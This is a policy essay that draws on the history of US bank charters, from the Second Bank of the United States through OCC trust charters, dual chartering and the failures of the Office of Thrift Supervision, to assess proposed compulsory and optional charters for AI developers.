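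Jackson vetoed the bill in July. In his *Bank Veto Message* he called the Bank's privileges close to a monopoly and argued that they had pushed its share price far above the original value, which amounted to "a gratuity of many millions to the stockholders". He also considered the Bank unconstitutional, despite the Supreme Court's ruling to the contrary. But he accepted that a national bank could be useful, and regretted that the bill contained none of the changes he thought essential.

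Webster, by now a senator, replied the next day, complaining that Jackson "states no terms, no qualifications, no conditions" on which he would accept a national bank. Webster was hardly impartial, but he had a point, because the threat of refusal can improve a company's conduct only if the company knows what it has to change. The Senate failed to override the veto, and Jackson won the election easily.

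Jackson then moved against the Bank before its charter expired. When his Treasury Secretary, William Duane, refused to stop placing federal money in the Bank, Jackson dismissed him and appointed Roger Taney, who gave the order in September 1833. The government would make new deposits in selected state banks and spend down its existing balance in the Bank. Clay accused Jackson of taking a power over the Treasury that the Constitution did not give him, and in 1834 the Senate censured the president.

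Taney defended the order in the Treasury Department's *Report from the Secretary of the Treasury*. He argued that the charter let him move the deposits whenever the public interest required it, even if the Bank had kept all its promises. He also worried about what would happen when the charter ended. The public held more than $18 million of the Bank's notes, which people valued because the government accepted them for taxes. If the notes lost that status while the government was also moving its deposits, he thought the distress might "compel Congress, against its wishes, to recharter the bank". Taney therefore wanted to end the government's relationship with the Bank gradually.

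Biddle did try to use distress in this way. The Bank was losing its largest depositor and had to reduce its lending somewhat, but he cut it further to pressure Congress. In January 1834 he wrote to William Appleton, the head of the Boston branch, that only "the evidence of suffering" would have any effect in Congress. An 1834 pamphlet in FRASER, a St. Louis Fed archive, describes stocks falling by 10 to 40 percent and companies unable to pay the interest on their debts. Its author sided with the Bank and had a motive to exaggerate, but merchants in several cities also complained of a shortage of credit.

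The pressure turned some of the Bank's supporters against it, and in April 1834 the House resolved by 134 votes to 82 that Congress should not renew the charter.

The Bank had also lent money to dozens of the members of Congress who would decide its future. Webster, one of its chief defenders in the Senate, was also its lawyer and owed it money. In December 1833, during the fight over the deposits, he wrote to Biddle that the Bank had not "renewed, or refreshed" his retainer as usual, and suggested that it send the retainer if it wished to keep him. Webster had defended the Bank since 1819 and might have voted the same way without pay, but the public had no way to know.

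The president appointed five of the Second Bank's directors, too few to control it, but they could report on what it did. In 1833 they sent Jackson an account of the Bank's spending on printing, which is reproduced in DigitalNC, a newspaper archive. Taney complained that Biddle had kept them off the committee that made many of the Bank's most important decisions.

### Why the government never sued

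Jackson never used the legal procedure for revoking the Bank's charter. Under section 23 of the 1816 act, a committee of either house could inspect the Bank's books and report whether it had violated its charter. If the committee found a violation, Congress could order a lawsuit. The president could order one on his own if he had reason to believe the Bank had violated its charter. The federal circuit court in Pennsylvania would require the Bank to show why it should not forfeit its charter, a jury would settle disputed facts, and the Supreme Court could review the judgment.

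In 1819 a House committee used its power to inspect the Second Bank's books to investigate the Bank's early management. The House decided against suing for forfeiture of its charter, but the inspection still improved the Bank. John Tyler, the future president, noted in a Senate report of 1834 that the committee's disclosures led to new directors and a change of policy.

Tyler's own committee investigated later accusations, and its findings suggest how hard a violation would have been to prove. One accusation concerned the Bank's paper money. The charter required the Bank's president and principal cashier to sign its notes, which became impractical as the business grew. The Bank asked Congress four times to relax the rule, but Congress never settled the matter. In 1827 the Bank's branches began issuing drafts on the head office in amounts as small as $5, which people used as money. Three lawyers,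 including the Attorney General, had advised that the drafts were legal, and the Treasury accepted them for taxes.

The committee's members could not agree whether the drafts violated the charter. A jury might well have disagreed too, and the Bank could have pointed out that the government had been accepting the drafts for years. Tyler found no violation and no concealment on Taney's complaint about Biddle's committee. The Senate that received the report had just censured Jackson, so this finding may have been lenient, but it would have helped the Bank in court.

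Jackson's main objection, that the Bank was too powerful to exist, would not have helped him in court, because a jury could decide only whether the Bank had broken its charter. A Philadelphia jury might also have sympathized with a large local employer, and an appeal could have used up much of the time the charter had left. Jackson could issue the veto and remove the deposits without going to court or proving wrongdoing. A government will often choose a political decision over a hard legal case, especially if it dislikes the company for reasons the charter does not cover.

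### Renewal every ten years

Under Jayapal's plan, AI companies would have to seek reapproval every ten years, half the term of either Bank. Like the Banks, they would have reason to cultivate legislators, and with many companies on different schedules, some developer would nearly always be lobbying to renew its charter.

A developer could also put pressure on Congress by warning that hospitals, businesses and government agencies would lose their AI systems if its charter lapsed. The threat would be weaker if customers could switch to a competitor, and Congress could more easily refuse one developer among several than the country's only national bank. If a few companies supplied most of the market, Congress would face pressure closer to what Biddle applied, even if the developer did nothing to make the disruption worse.

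Ten years is also a long time in AI safety. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, so a charter granted in 2016 would have predated it. Renewal could not replace continuous supervision, but it could give the public a set time to reconsider all of a company's charter conditions together.

Congress could reduce some of the dangers when it wrote the law. It could publish the grounds for refusal in advance, so that a company would know what to fix. It could require a decision outside an election year and two years before the charter expired, so that customers would have time to move. It could also bar applicants from lending to legislators or hiring them. None of these rules would stop a determined majority from closing a company it disliked, as the First Bank's opponents closed the bank.

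When the Second Bank lost its federal charter in 1836, Pennsylvania gave it a state charter, and it stayed in business until it failed in 1841. When Congress returned to chartering banks in 1863, it set general terms and let a Treasury official decide which banks met them.

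## The national bank charter since 1863

When the Civil War began in 1861, the federal government again had no national bank to borrow from. Some 1,500 state-chartered banks printed the country's paper money in thousands of designs, and merchants often accepted notes from distant banks only at a discount. Congress tried to solve both problems with the National Currency Act of 1863, which it replaced in 1864 with the law now called the National Bank Act. Any five people who met the terms could form a national bank. The bank had to buy federal bonds and deposit them with the Treasury, which supplied it with uniform banknotes worth up to 90 percent of the bonds' value. If the bank failed, the Treasury would redeem the notes and sell the bonds to cover the cost.

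In *Rebuilding Banking Law*, the legal scholars Menand and Ricks regard the new system as the Bank of the United States in another form. Samuel Hooper, the congressman who did most of the drafting, compared it to the old Bank "divided into many parts". Each part would have its own shareholders and directors, so no single banker could hold the power Nicholas Biddle had as the old Bank's president. Congress still let private investors create money. As added safeguards, it kept national banks out of other businesses, spread them around the country, and put them under the supervision of a new Treasury official, the Comptroller of the Currency.

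The first national bank charters lasted twenty years, like those of the two Banks of the United States. As the national bank charters neared expiry, Congress passed a general law in 1882 instead of voting on each bank. The law let the Comptroller extend a charter for another twenty years after a special examination of the bank's condition. Congress dropped fixed terms in the 1920s. The 1882 law is a better model for Pramila Jayapal's ten-year renewals than the votes of 1811 and 1832, because a sound bank could expect to keep its charter whichever party was in power.

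### The tax on state banknotes

State banks did not have to convert, and few did at first. They could already issue notes without tying up money in federal bonds. A national charter also brought higher capital requirements in many places, compulsory reserves and, from 1864, a ban on mortgage lending. The Treasury at first expected a converting bank to replace its established name with a numbered one, such as Second National Bank, but the 1864 act let converting banks keep their names. Some bankers also remembered that Andrew Jackson had vetoed the recharter of the last federally chartered bank. In 1863 the country had 66 national banks and 1,466 state banks, and in mid-1864 state banks still outnumbered national ones by more than two to one.

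In March 1865 Congress imposed a 10 percent tax on state banknotes, to take effect the following year. The tax ended the business of issuing state notes, because a bank that lent its own notes at 6 or 7 percent interest would lose money on them. The number of national banks rose from 1,294 in the middle of 1865 to 1,640 by 1868, while the number of state banks fell from 349 to 247. The better terms of 1864 explain some of this shift, since conversions had begun to speed up before the tax passed. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in *Veazie Bank v. Fenno* (1869). John Marshall had earlier barred Maryland from taxing a federal bank because a tax can destroy what it falls on, and Congress had now used a tax that way against the states' banks.

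National banks' lead over state banks did not last, because the tax applied only to notes. A bank can also lend by adding money to the borrower's account, which the borrower can then spend by check. Menand and Ricks explain that state banks turned to deposits and checks instead of notes. Many states also required less capital than the federal government did and allowed loans secured by farmland. By the early 1890s, state banks outnumbered national banks again.

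Congress had defined the activity it wanted to control by the form it took in the 1860s. An AI charter could fail in the same way if it applied only to companies that use more than a fixed amount of computing power to train a model. A developer can also get better results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers, or by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. A statute could set an initial threshold and require the regulator to revise it as methods change.

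### Applying for a charter today

The National Bank Act, in title 12 of the United States Code, still governs the chartering of national banks, and an OCC regulation, 12 CFR 5.20, sets out the procedure. At least five organizers sign articles of association and a certificate stating the bank's name, location and capital. They send the OCC a business plan covering at least three years, with financial projections and background reports on the people who will run the bank. They also publish a notice so that the public can comment.

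Section 5.20 directs the OCC to consider whether the organizers know banking law, whether the managers and directors are competent to run the proposed business, and whether the bank will have enough capital. The OCC must also consider whether the bank can reasonably expect to become and remain profitable, and whether it will operate safely. Answering these questions requires judgment rather than measurement. The statute, 12 U.S.C. 27(a), calls for "a careful examination of the facts." Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2026) points out in a comment to the OCC that the statute also directs the Comptroller to refuse a bank formed for purposes outside the law.

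If the OCC is satisfied with the plan, it gives preliminary conditional approval. The organizers may then raise capital, hire staff and build their systems, but may not open for business. The approval lapses if they do not raise the capital within twelve months or open within eighteen. OCC staff inspect the bank before it opens, and if it is ready, the Comptroller grants final approval by issuing the charter certificate. A bank that wants insured deposits needs separate approval from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

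The crypto exchange Coinbase has only preliminary conditional approval for a charter. It applied on October 3, 2025, according to American Banker's *Bank trade group opposes Coinbase charter application*, and received that approval on April 2, 2026. New York's attorney general then sued Coinbase, alleging that it ran illegal prediction markets. The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), a trade group for small banks, argued that the OCC should resolve the questions this raised about the company's character before granting final approval, CU Times (2026) reports. The interval between the two approvals is useful because new evidence can still count against an applicant before the new bank has customers.

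Many charter conditions are specific to one bank. The OCC writes them into the approval letter and may also require an operating agreement, a contract that binds the bank after it opens. When Anchorage Digital became the first crypto company with a national trust charter in 2021, its agreement set capital and liquidity requirements for that bank alone, according to Duke University's *Why the OCC’s Stablecoin Charter Push Is Illegal* (2026). Under 12 U.S.C. 1818, the OCC can enforce written conditions and agreements with orders and fines, without revoking the charter. In 2022 it ordered Anchorage to fix its controls against money laundering. Anchorage kept its charter while the order was in effect, and the OCC lifted the order three years later.

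OCC examiners inspect each bank every twelve months, or every eighteen if it is small and sound. They rate its capital, loan quality, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market movements, and give it an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5. The ratings are confidential, but a bad one can raise the bank's insurance premiums and prevent it from expanding.

An AI regulator could copy most of this sequence. It could approve a developer's security and testing plans before a large training run and check the finished arrangements before release. It could also set conditions for a particular risk, such as a model unusually good at hacking. The profitability test is relevant too, because a developer running out of money has a strong reason to release a model early. But the OCC mostly judges banks before they open, while the leading AI developers already have customers and finished models.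 Congress would have to let them keep operating while the regulator considered their applications, and refusing one would mean closing a working business.

### The business of banking

A national bank may do only what the law permits. Section 24 of title 12 lists taking deposits, lending, dealing in currency and a few other activities, along with "incidental powers" needed to carry on the business of banking. The Supreme Court decided in 1995 that this business extends beyond the listed activities and that the OCC has reasonable discretion to decide what else it includes. CSBS (2026), a letter from the association of state bank supervisors, complains that the OCC has allowed national banks to provide courier services, data processing and internet access.

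The second structural rule limits who may own a bank. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 largely prevents a company that controls a bank from also owning a commercial business such as a retailer. Without such a rule, a store's bank might refuse loans to competing stores, or lend recklessly to its parent and leave the deposit insurance fund with the losses. One exception is that companies of any kind may own an industrial loan company, a type of insured bank that some states charter. Freshfields' *Chartering a New Path Toward Banking* (2025) reports that four carmakers had applications pending.

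Zaring (2025) argues in *Skinny Charters* that the separation of banking and commerce has broken down mostly because commercial companies have moved into finance. Walmart offers financial services in about half of its stores, and technology companies process payments and make loans, often through partnerships with banks. Zaring would accept this and offer limited charters for single services such as payments, which would increase competition and bring the newcomers under supervision. Menand and Ricks would instead restore the old boundary, because they blame financial crises largely on companies that issue substitutes for deposits without being banks. They agree with Zaring that the present boundary does not do what Congress intended.

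Jayapal's framework borrows both rules when it separates AI models from computing infrastructure and keeps AI companies out of search, retail and other sectors. The reasons for separation partly apply to AI developers. A developer whose model runs a shop's customer service could favor its own shop, much as a bank could. But AI developers have no deposit insurance fund, so the financial reason is weaker. Separation could even make a developer less cautious, since Google can pay for a delayed model out of its search profits, while a company that sells only AI has no other income. A narrower rule could forbid developers from discriminating against customers who compete with them, without restricting the developers' other businesses.

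### What a bank gets in return

A national bank can operate in every state under one main regulator, the OCC. Federal law overrides state laws that would prevent or significantly interfere with the bank's permitted activities, but the bank must obey other state laws, such as ordinary contract law. Which state laws apply is often disputed. In August 2026, states sued the OCC over its attempt to override state law on mortgage escrow accounts. They argue in a complaint by the Oregon Department of Justice (2026) that Congress required national banks to pay interest on these accounts where state law demands it.

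The charter also makes a bank eligible for an account at the Federal Reserve, which lets it send payments directly instead of paying another bank to send them. Freshfields notes that the Federal Reserve may refuse to open one. The Federal Reserve has been wary of uninsured banks, and in May 2026 it proposed a limited account for payments only, without interest or emergency loans. People will also leave money in an insured bank at low interest because they know the government will repay them if the bank fails.

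Jayapal's AI charter would offer nothing comparable. Developers can already sell throughout the country, and state laws would still apply to them. The government needed to attract applicants in 1863, but it would not need to do so for the AI charter, which would be compulsory. But a developer that gained only permission to continue its existing business would have good reason to fight the bill, and to move some of its work abroad if the bill passed.

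The most valuable benefit Congress could offer developers would probably be a single set of national rules in place of state AI laws, but this could also do the most harm to safety if the federal rules are weak or go unenforced. Congress could limit that harm by overriding state rules only on subjects the charter covers, and only while the regulator is actually examining companies. It could also offer access to government computing power, classified warnings about attackers, or federal contracts without overriding state law. These benefits would give a developer more to lose if it broke its charter conditions. They should not include a promise of financial rescue, because a developer that expected one could take greater risks.

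### The dispute over trust charters

A trust company looks after property for other people, for example as trustee of a family fund or executor of a will. It acts as a fiduciary, so it must put the client's interests ahead of its own. The OCC supervises about 60 national banks limited to trust business. Most take no insured deposits, so their parent companies are usually exempt from the Bank Holding Company Act and Federal Reserve supervision. A trust charter therefore provides much of the value of a bank charter with fewer of its duties. Insurance companies, asset managers and even a private college have used trust charters to enter this part of banking, according to Zaring.

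The OCC had earlier tried to create a special charter for financial technology companies. It announced the plan in 2016 and invited applications in 2018, but CSBS sued twice to stop it, and no bank opened under that charter. The trust charter gave the agency another way to admit many of the same companies. In January 2021 its chief counsel, Jonathan Gould, issued Interpretive Letter 1176, which let a national trust bank do almost anything a state allowed its own trust companies to do, including non-fiduciary work. Gould became Comptroller in 2025.

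By then crypto companies had a stronger reason to apply. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 regulates stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. It effectively limits a state-supervised issuer to $10 billion in stablecoins, according to Duke University, so a company that hopes to grow larger needs federal approval. On December 12, 2025, the OCC conditionally approved five trust charters, including one for Circle, a large stablecoin issuer. The same day, ICBA (2025) objected that these companies wanted the benefits of a bank charter without the full scope of bank regulation.

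On January 12, 2026, the OCC proposed to reword section 5.20, a regulation that described trust banks as limited to "fiduciary activities". The new text would limit them to "the operations of a trust company and activities related thereto", a phrase that Congress added to the National Bank Act in 1978. The agency received nineteen comments, five of them in favor. It adopted the change without amendment in *National Bank Chartering* (2026), a final rule that took effect on April 1.

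Critics accept that a trust bank may do some nonfiduciary work, but most argue that it must be a trust company first. Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund stresses the word "and" in the 1978 phrase, arguing that related activities may accompany trust business but cannot exist without it. A federal appeals court took a similar view in 1979, when it read "trust company" in this law to mean a company's fiduciary operations. CSBS adds that if a bank could choose any single activity the law permits, the OCC could charter an internet provider as a bank. Brandon Milhorn, the head of CSBS, used the term "Franken-charters" for the resulting charters, which combine parts of different kinds of bank.

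The OCC replied that it was only copying the words of the statute and did not mean to expand or contract its authority. It argued that "trust" and "fiduciary" should have different meanings because Congress had used them in different provisions. It dismissed the appeals court's reading as a remark the case had not required. It also pointed to custody, the safekeeping of assets, which it generally regards as nonfiduciary. National trust banks hold nearly $2 trillion in custody or safekeeping accounts, and the OCC had chartered banks that did such work before and after it wrote the old wording in 2003.

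Custody shows that a trust bank may do more than fiduciary work, but it leaves open whether a company can be a trust bank if custody, payments or stablecoins are its main business. CSBS had asked the OCC to settle this question, but the OCC declined, putting the required amount of fiduciary work outside the scope of its rule. It will decide case by case, so a series of approvals will determine that amount. Zaring ran earlier decisions through plagiarism software and found that the OCC tends to repeat its own precedents.

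The OCC then gave Circle final approval for a trust bank charter in July (Lucy, 2026, *Circle is granted a trust bank charter from the OCC*). In August it conditionally approved World Liberty Financial, a crypto company that members of President Trump's family co-founded (Lucy, 2026, *Trump-linked crypto firm gets OCC nod for trust bank charter*). The president can dismiss the Comptroller, and in February more than thirty Democrats in Congress had warned of political influence on the chartering process. The decision may have been fair, since the OCC had already approved similar companies without ties to the president's family. But Duke University notes that the agency kept most details of the applicants' plans from the public, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare the cases.

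On October 2, 2026, ICBA sued, arguing that the OCC had exceeded its authority by giving trust charters to crypto companies (Williams, 2026, *ICBA sues OCC over trust charters*). The suit puts 21 recent charters in doubt (Sanneh, 2026, *Post-Chevron landscape gives trust bank challengers the edge*), and it is easier to win than it would have been a few years ago. Under the 1984 *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what the 1978 phrase means. If ICBA wins, companies that followed the OCC's instructions could lose charters their customers already rely on.

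A National AI Charter Authority would have even more room for interpretation, because terms such as "AI company" and "high-risk system" have not been defined by a century of practice, as banking terms have. A friendly administration could create a charter with light requirements for favored developers and present it as a clarification. Congress could make that harder by writing the minimum safety duties into the statute, barring the Authority from waiving them, and requiring it to publish its reasons for each approval along with as much of the application as security allows.

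Someone would also need the right to sue. Small banks can challenge the OCC because they compete with the companies it charters. An AI developer could challenge a rival's charter, but it would have little reason to attack a lenient rule it hoped to use. People who fear a catastrophe that has not happened usually cannot show the concrete injury that federal courts require. State attorneys general would be better placed to sue if the charter law gave them an explicit role. Jayapal's framework already includes a council of them, but only an advisory one.

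## State or federal charter: letting companies choose their regulator

American banks can choose between a state charter and a national one, an arrangement called dual chartering. In *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy*, Hodges and Cochrane (2025) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, propose a similar choice for AI companies. Congress would authorize both the states and the federal government to issue AI charters, and companies would be free to decline them. They wrote a month after the Senate voted overwhelmingly to drop a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. They thought that measure went too far, but they still wanted to spare companies fifty different sets of rules.

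### The Heritage proposal

States and federal agencies would compete to offer charters with different standards. A charter could cover a whole model or a single product. In return for some protection from civil lawsuits, the company would have to meet the issuer's standards on transparency, child safety, payment for content, data handling, ideological bias and alignment with users' values. A company without a charter would remain under ordinary state law. If xAI chartered its Grok model in Texas, for example, California could not impose conflicting or stricter rules on the subjects the charter covered.

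Hodges and Cochrane compare choosing a regulator to choosing where to incorporate, but the law of the state where a company incorporates mostly governs its internal affairs. A Californian injured by a product can sue under California law wherever the maker is incorporated. Under the Heritage plan, Texas, where Californians cannot vote, would decide how well the law protects them from Grok.

Credit cards are a closer precedent. In *Marquette National Bank v. First of Omaha Service Corp.* (1978), the Supreme Court let a national bank charge customers in other states the interest rate its home state allowed. South Dakota and Delaware then removed their interest rate caps to attract banks, and Citibank moved its card business to South Dakota. Other states kept their caps but could no longer enforce them against the largest card issuers.

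Hodges and Cochrane expect "minimum federal protections" to prevent a race to the bottom among the states, but they do not list these protections or name an agency to enforce them. Their standards for charters also leave out catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps build weapons or escapes human control, so the federal minimum would have to cover those too.

### The case for a choice of regulator

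At the end of 2024, 3,551 of the country's 4,482 banks had state charters. In *Benefits of Dual Banking System Supervision in Uncharted Waters*, a speech on behalf of state supervisors, Milhorn (2025) attributes this to the supervisors' knowledge of local markets. He also argues that disagreement among regulators stops bad proposals from becoming rules, and that a single agency with a single leader would make supervision more political. More political supervision is a reasonable worry about the single authority in Pramila Jayapal's compulsory federal charter.

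State charters have also left room for experiment. In 1972, savings banks in Massachusetts began to offer what were in effect interest-bearing checking accounts, which federal law had long prohibited at commercial banks. The accounts were popular, and Congress allowed them nationwide from 1981. Nobody yet knows which AI safety rules work best, so there is a similar case for letting several states try different ones.

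Letting companies choose their charter also lets them escape an incompetent or hostile regulator. For example, a developer that had quarreled with the president could take a state charter instead of a federal one.

Competition need not favor the most lenient regulator. Large banks tend to choose national charters, even though state supervision is often cheaper, because a national charter shields them from many conflicting state laws. Baker (2025), in *The OCC has lead role in defending our dual banking system*, warns on behalf of the American Bankers Association that without this protection, one state could require what another forbids. But under the Heritage plan, a Texas charter would also override California's rules, so AI developers would not have large banks' main reason for accepting a federal supervisor.

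### State and federal examiners at the same banks

It is hard to tell whether state regulators are more lenient by comparing the ratings they give, because banks choose their charters and weak banks may seek out lenient supervisors. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Inconsistent Regulators*. Under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, on a schedule that does not depend on how the bank is doing. Using examinations from 1996 to 2010, the researchers could therefore compare the ratings that the two kinds of examiner gave the same bank under the same rules.

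Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades, and state examiners made the rest. The federal share was 69 percent for downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, the point at which regulators become seriously concerned. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the management rating, where examiners have the most discretion.

Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower profits under federal examiners, but they did not slow their lending. Some began to adjust their accounts in the six months before a federal examination, which suggests that they expected federal examiners to be stricter.

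The banks' later record suggests that federal examiners were not simply too harsh. States with a wider gap between federal and state ratings had more bank failures. A bank that federal examiners had rated much more harshly than state examiners was also more likely to get into serious trouble later. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap was associated with a 40 percent higher likelihood of such trouble. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that leniency caused the trouble. The abstract of the published *Inconsistent Regulators* is more cautious than the 2013 draft and concludes only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

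The researchers found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. Examiners were stricter in states where more of them later moved into finance, perhaps because those states had more capable staff. Training and experience also made state examiners stricter. Local economic conditions had the largest effect. A one-standard-deviation rise in a state's unemployment rate widened the gap by about half. State officials seemed reluctant to crack down when jobs and credit were scarce, which is also when weak banks are most dangerous. Officials hoping to attract data centers and AI companies to their state could be similarly reluctant.

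Lenient states also had more newly chartered and relocated banks. Before 1980, many national banks switched to state charters to escape the Federal Reserve's reserve requirements. But most banks in the study were small, while frontier developers are more like the giant lenders that could choose between two federal regulators before the 2008 financial crisis.

### The Office of Thrift Supervision

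Congress created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, to charter and supervise thrifts, which mostly make home loans. Like the OCC, it was part of the Treasury. Thrifts funded it by paying fees every six months, based on their size, condition and complexity, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. OTS therefore gained income when a large bank became a thrift and lost income when a large thrift left its supervision.

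In November 2006, the mortgage lender Countrywide announced that it would give up its national bank charter and move $88.9 billion of assets to a thrift, according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006). The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) approved the change, and the bank was due to become a thrift on March 12, 2007. Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, told National Mortgage News that the new charter suited a company focused on real estate finance.

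Agarwal and colleagues, citing the federal commission that investigated the financial crisis, give less flattering reasons for Countrywide's switch to OTS. The OCC had been looking more closely at Countrywide's property appraisals, and the Federal Reserve disliked option adjustable-rate mortgages, which let borrowers pay less than the interest due, so that their debts grew. HousingWire reported that Countrywide's old regulators had also made it record an immediate loss when it eased the terms of a loan. OTS did not require this if the company could show that the collateral was still strong. In 2008, as Countrywide's losses mounted, Bank of America bought it.

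Washington Mutual was OTS's largest thrift and paid it at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, or 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue. OTS examiners spent more than 31,000 hours there in 2007, according to *Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson* (Thorson, 2010), testimony by the Treasury's inspector general. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual and its affiliate Long Beach from 2004 to 2008.

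Even so, OTS rated Washington Mutual "fundamentally sound" every year from 2001 to 2007. The agency relied largely on managers' assurances that they would fix the problems, and on the thrift's own system for tracking whether they had. It took no enforcement action over safety and soundness until 2008, after heavy losses had begun. Thorson describes the two actions it took then as "very weak". The thrift failed that September with $307 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in American history.

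The FDIC insured Washington Mutual's deposits and had the power to step in. But in 2006 OTS limited the number of FDIC staff at the bank, denied them data and refused to let them join an examination. The FDIC could still have brought its own enforcement action. A senior official told Senate investigators that the other agencies would have seen that as an "act of war", according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

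It is hard to say how much of this leniency came from the fees. The subcommittee found that OTS treated banks as "constituents" but also held back because Washington Mutual was making money. The OCC depends on fees too, and Thorson criticizes both agencies for spotting problems early and acting late. Fees probably put more pressure on OTS because one thrift supplied so much of its income and because Countrywide had recently shown that a large lender could switch regulators.

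OTS officials also helped a thrift hide its weakness. In May 2008, auditors concluded that IndyMac's capital at the end of March had been below 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets, the minimum for a "well-capitalized" bank. Below that level, IndyMac would have needed the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits, which intermediaries place with banks on behalf of savers. IndyMac's parent company put in $50 million on May 9. The head of OTS's western office, which also supervised Washington Mutual, let IndyMac count $18 million of it as though it had arrived by March 31.

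These findings come from the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009), which identified five thrifts besides IndyMac that had backdated capital. In one case, OTS's senior deputy director had ordered the backdating. OTS made only one of the six thrifts correct its accounts. According to International Business Times' *U.S. bank regulators directed capital backdating*, an agency spokesman said the cases amounted to "a piece of paper in a file", because a written promise of the money would have made the accounting acceptable. But the parent company had to sign the promise before the quarter ended, and IndyMac's parent had not. OTS closed IndyMac in July 2008, at an estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund of $10.7 billion.

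The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished OTS, the most lenient agency, and transferred the supervision of federal thrifts to the OCC, which took over in July 2011. Banks could still look for another lenient regulator, and Agarwal and colleagues note reports that many small banks then switched from federal to state charters.

### Would a federal minimum be enough?

An optional AI charter could put more pressure on state regulators than OTS faced. Only a few companies train frontier models, so if a state paid for its AI office with charter fees, a single developer could supply most of the budget. Washington Mutual never supplied more than about 15 percent of OTS's budget. If changing charters were as easy as reincorporating, a developer could threaten to leave without moving any staff or data centers. The chartering state would collect the fees, while most of the people a dangerous model might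 harm would live elsewhere. Protection from lawsuits would weaken another check on a developer whose regulator was too lenient.

Minimum federal standards would stop a state from granting a charter with no safety duties, but would not guarantee that every state enforced them. State and federal examiners reached different ratings under identical banking rules. IndyMac had to meet a numerical standard, and an official still helped it appear to do so. Officials would have even more discretion in judging whether a developer had tested a model thoroughly or had adequate safeguards against misuse.

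Enforcing the federal minimum would therefore require federal inspectors with their own right to examine models and test results. They should also be able to suspend a charter's liability protection without the state's consent. The FDIC had similar authority over Washington Mutual but was reluctant to use it, so the law should require inspectors to act in certain cases, such as when a developer conceals a failed safety test. Agarwal and colleagues recommend "tripwires" of this kind, which would let a more distant regulator intervene in large banks and during downturns.

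Congress could also make it harder to shop for a charter. The Dodd-Frank Act generally stops a bank under a formal order over a significant problem from switching between state and national charters if its current regulator objects. An AI law would need to go further, because a company can leave during an investigation, before its regulator issues any order. The law could bar a developer from switching until any open investigation ended, and keep all of the old regulator's demands in force after a switch. Developers could pay their fees into a national fund that supported every chartering office according to its workload, so that no office lost money by being strict.

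Jayapal's compulsory charter would deal with the threat of switching more simply, by leaving developers no other American regulator to choose. But charter fees would fund her Authority too, so it would lose income if it closed a large developer. Congress could fund the Authority from general taxes instead, though developers could then lobby to cut its budget.

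## The Federal Reserve: compulsory membership and mixed control

In 1913 Congress created a central bank, the Federal Reserve, to lend to sound banks during panics like the one of 1907. The new system needed the banks' capital and reserves, so the Federal Reserve Act required every national bank to join or forfeit its charter. State banks could stay out, so researchers can compare banks that faced the threat of losing their charters with banks that did not.

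### Join or lose the charter

Section 2 of the Act gave each national bank sixty days from December 23, 1913, to accept the new terms in writing. The penalty for missing this deadline was fairly mild at first. According to the original text on govinfo, a government archive, officials could give the bank thirty days' notice to stop acting as a reserve agent, a profitable business in which city banks held part of smaller banks' required reserves.

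Officials divided the country into districts, each with its own Reserve Bank. Once notified, a national bank had thirty days to subscribe for stock in its Reserve Bank equal to 6 percent of its own capital and surplus, according to the text in FRASER. If it had not joined a year after the Act passed, it would forfeit all its rights as a national bank.

A court had to confirm the forfeiture. Under *12 U.S.C. § 501a*, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the Comptroller of the Currency sues in a federal court in the bank's district, at the direction of the Federal Reserve Board. The provision is still law, and it also makes forfeiture the penalty for breaking other parts of the Act. A new national bank must join the Federal Reserve System when it opens or face the same penalty, according to Schlager Group's *Federal Reserve Act of 1913*.

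Nearly all of the country's roughly 7,500 national banks joined the Federal Reserve System. Officials could tell at once whether a bank had complied, which made the threat to take away its charter easy to carry out. Membership also cost little at first, since banks had to pay in only half of their subscription and could earn a 6 percent dividend on that half. A bank that still objected could convert to a state charter and stay in business. The episode shows that banks will accept a clear and inexpensive condition to keep a charter. It is much weaker evidence about a condition that would cost a company a large part of its profits.

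By June 1917 only 53 state banks had joined the Federal Reserve, fewer than one in a hundred. Membership meant holding reserves there without interest, and many small banks would have lost the fees they charged for paying checks sent from other towns. Congress amended the Act that month to let state members keep the powers their states had given them and leave on six months' notice. Those terms, and President Wilson's appeal to banks' patriotism during the First World War, brought the number above 900 by the end of 1918, but most state banks never joined. Developers would probably also decline an optional AI charter if its duties outweighed its benefits.

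### Who owns and runs the Reserve Banks

The twelve Reserve Banks are chartered corporations with public duties and private owners. To form each one, officials picked five banks in its district to sign an organization certificate, as EconBiz's *The Federal reserve act* describes; Congress did not pass a special act for each. The member banks own all the stock, but they cannot sell it or use it as collateral, and the law caps their dividends. After paying dividends and keeping a limited surplus, the Reserve Banks send their remaining profits to the Treasury.

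Each Reserve Bank has nine directors, three from each class:

| Class | Who chooses the directors | Who may serve |
|---|---|---|
| A | Member banks | Representatives of the member banks, usually bankers |
| B | Member banks | Representatives of the public who are not officers, directors or employees of a bank |
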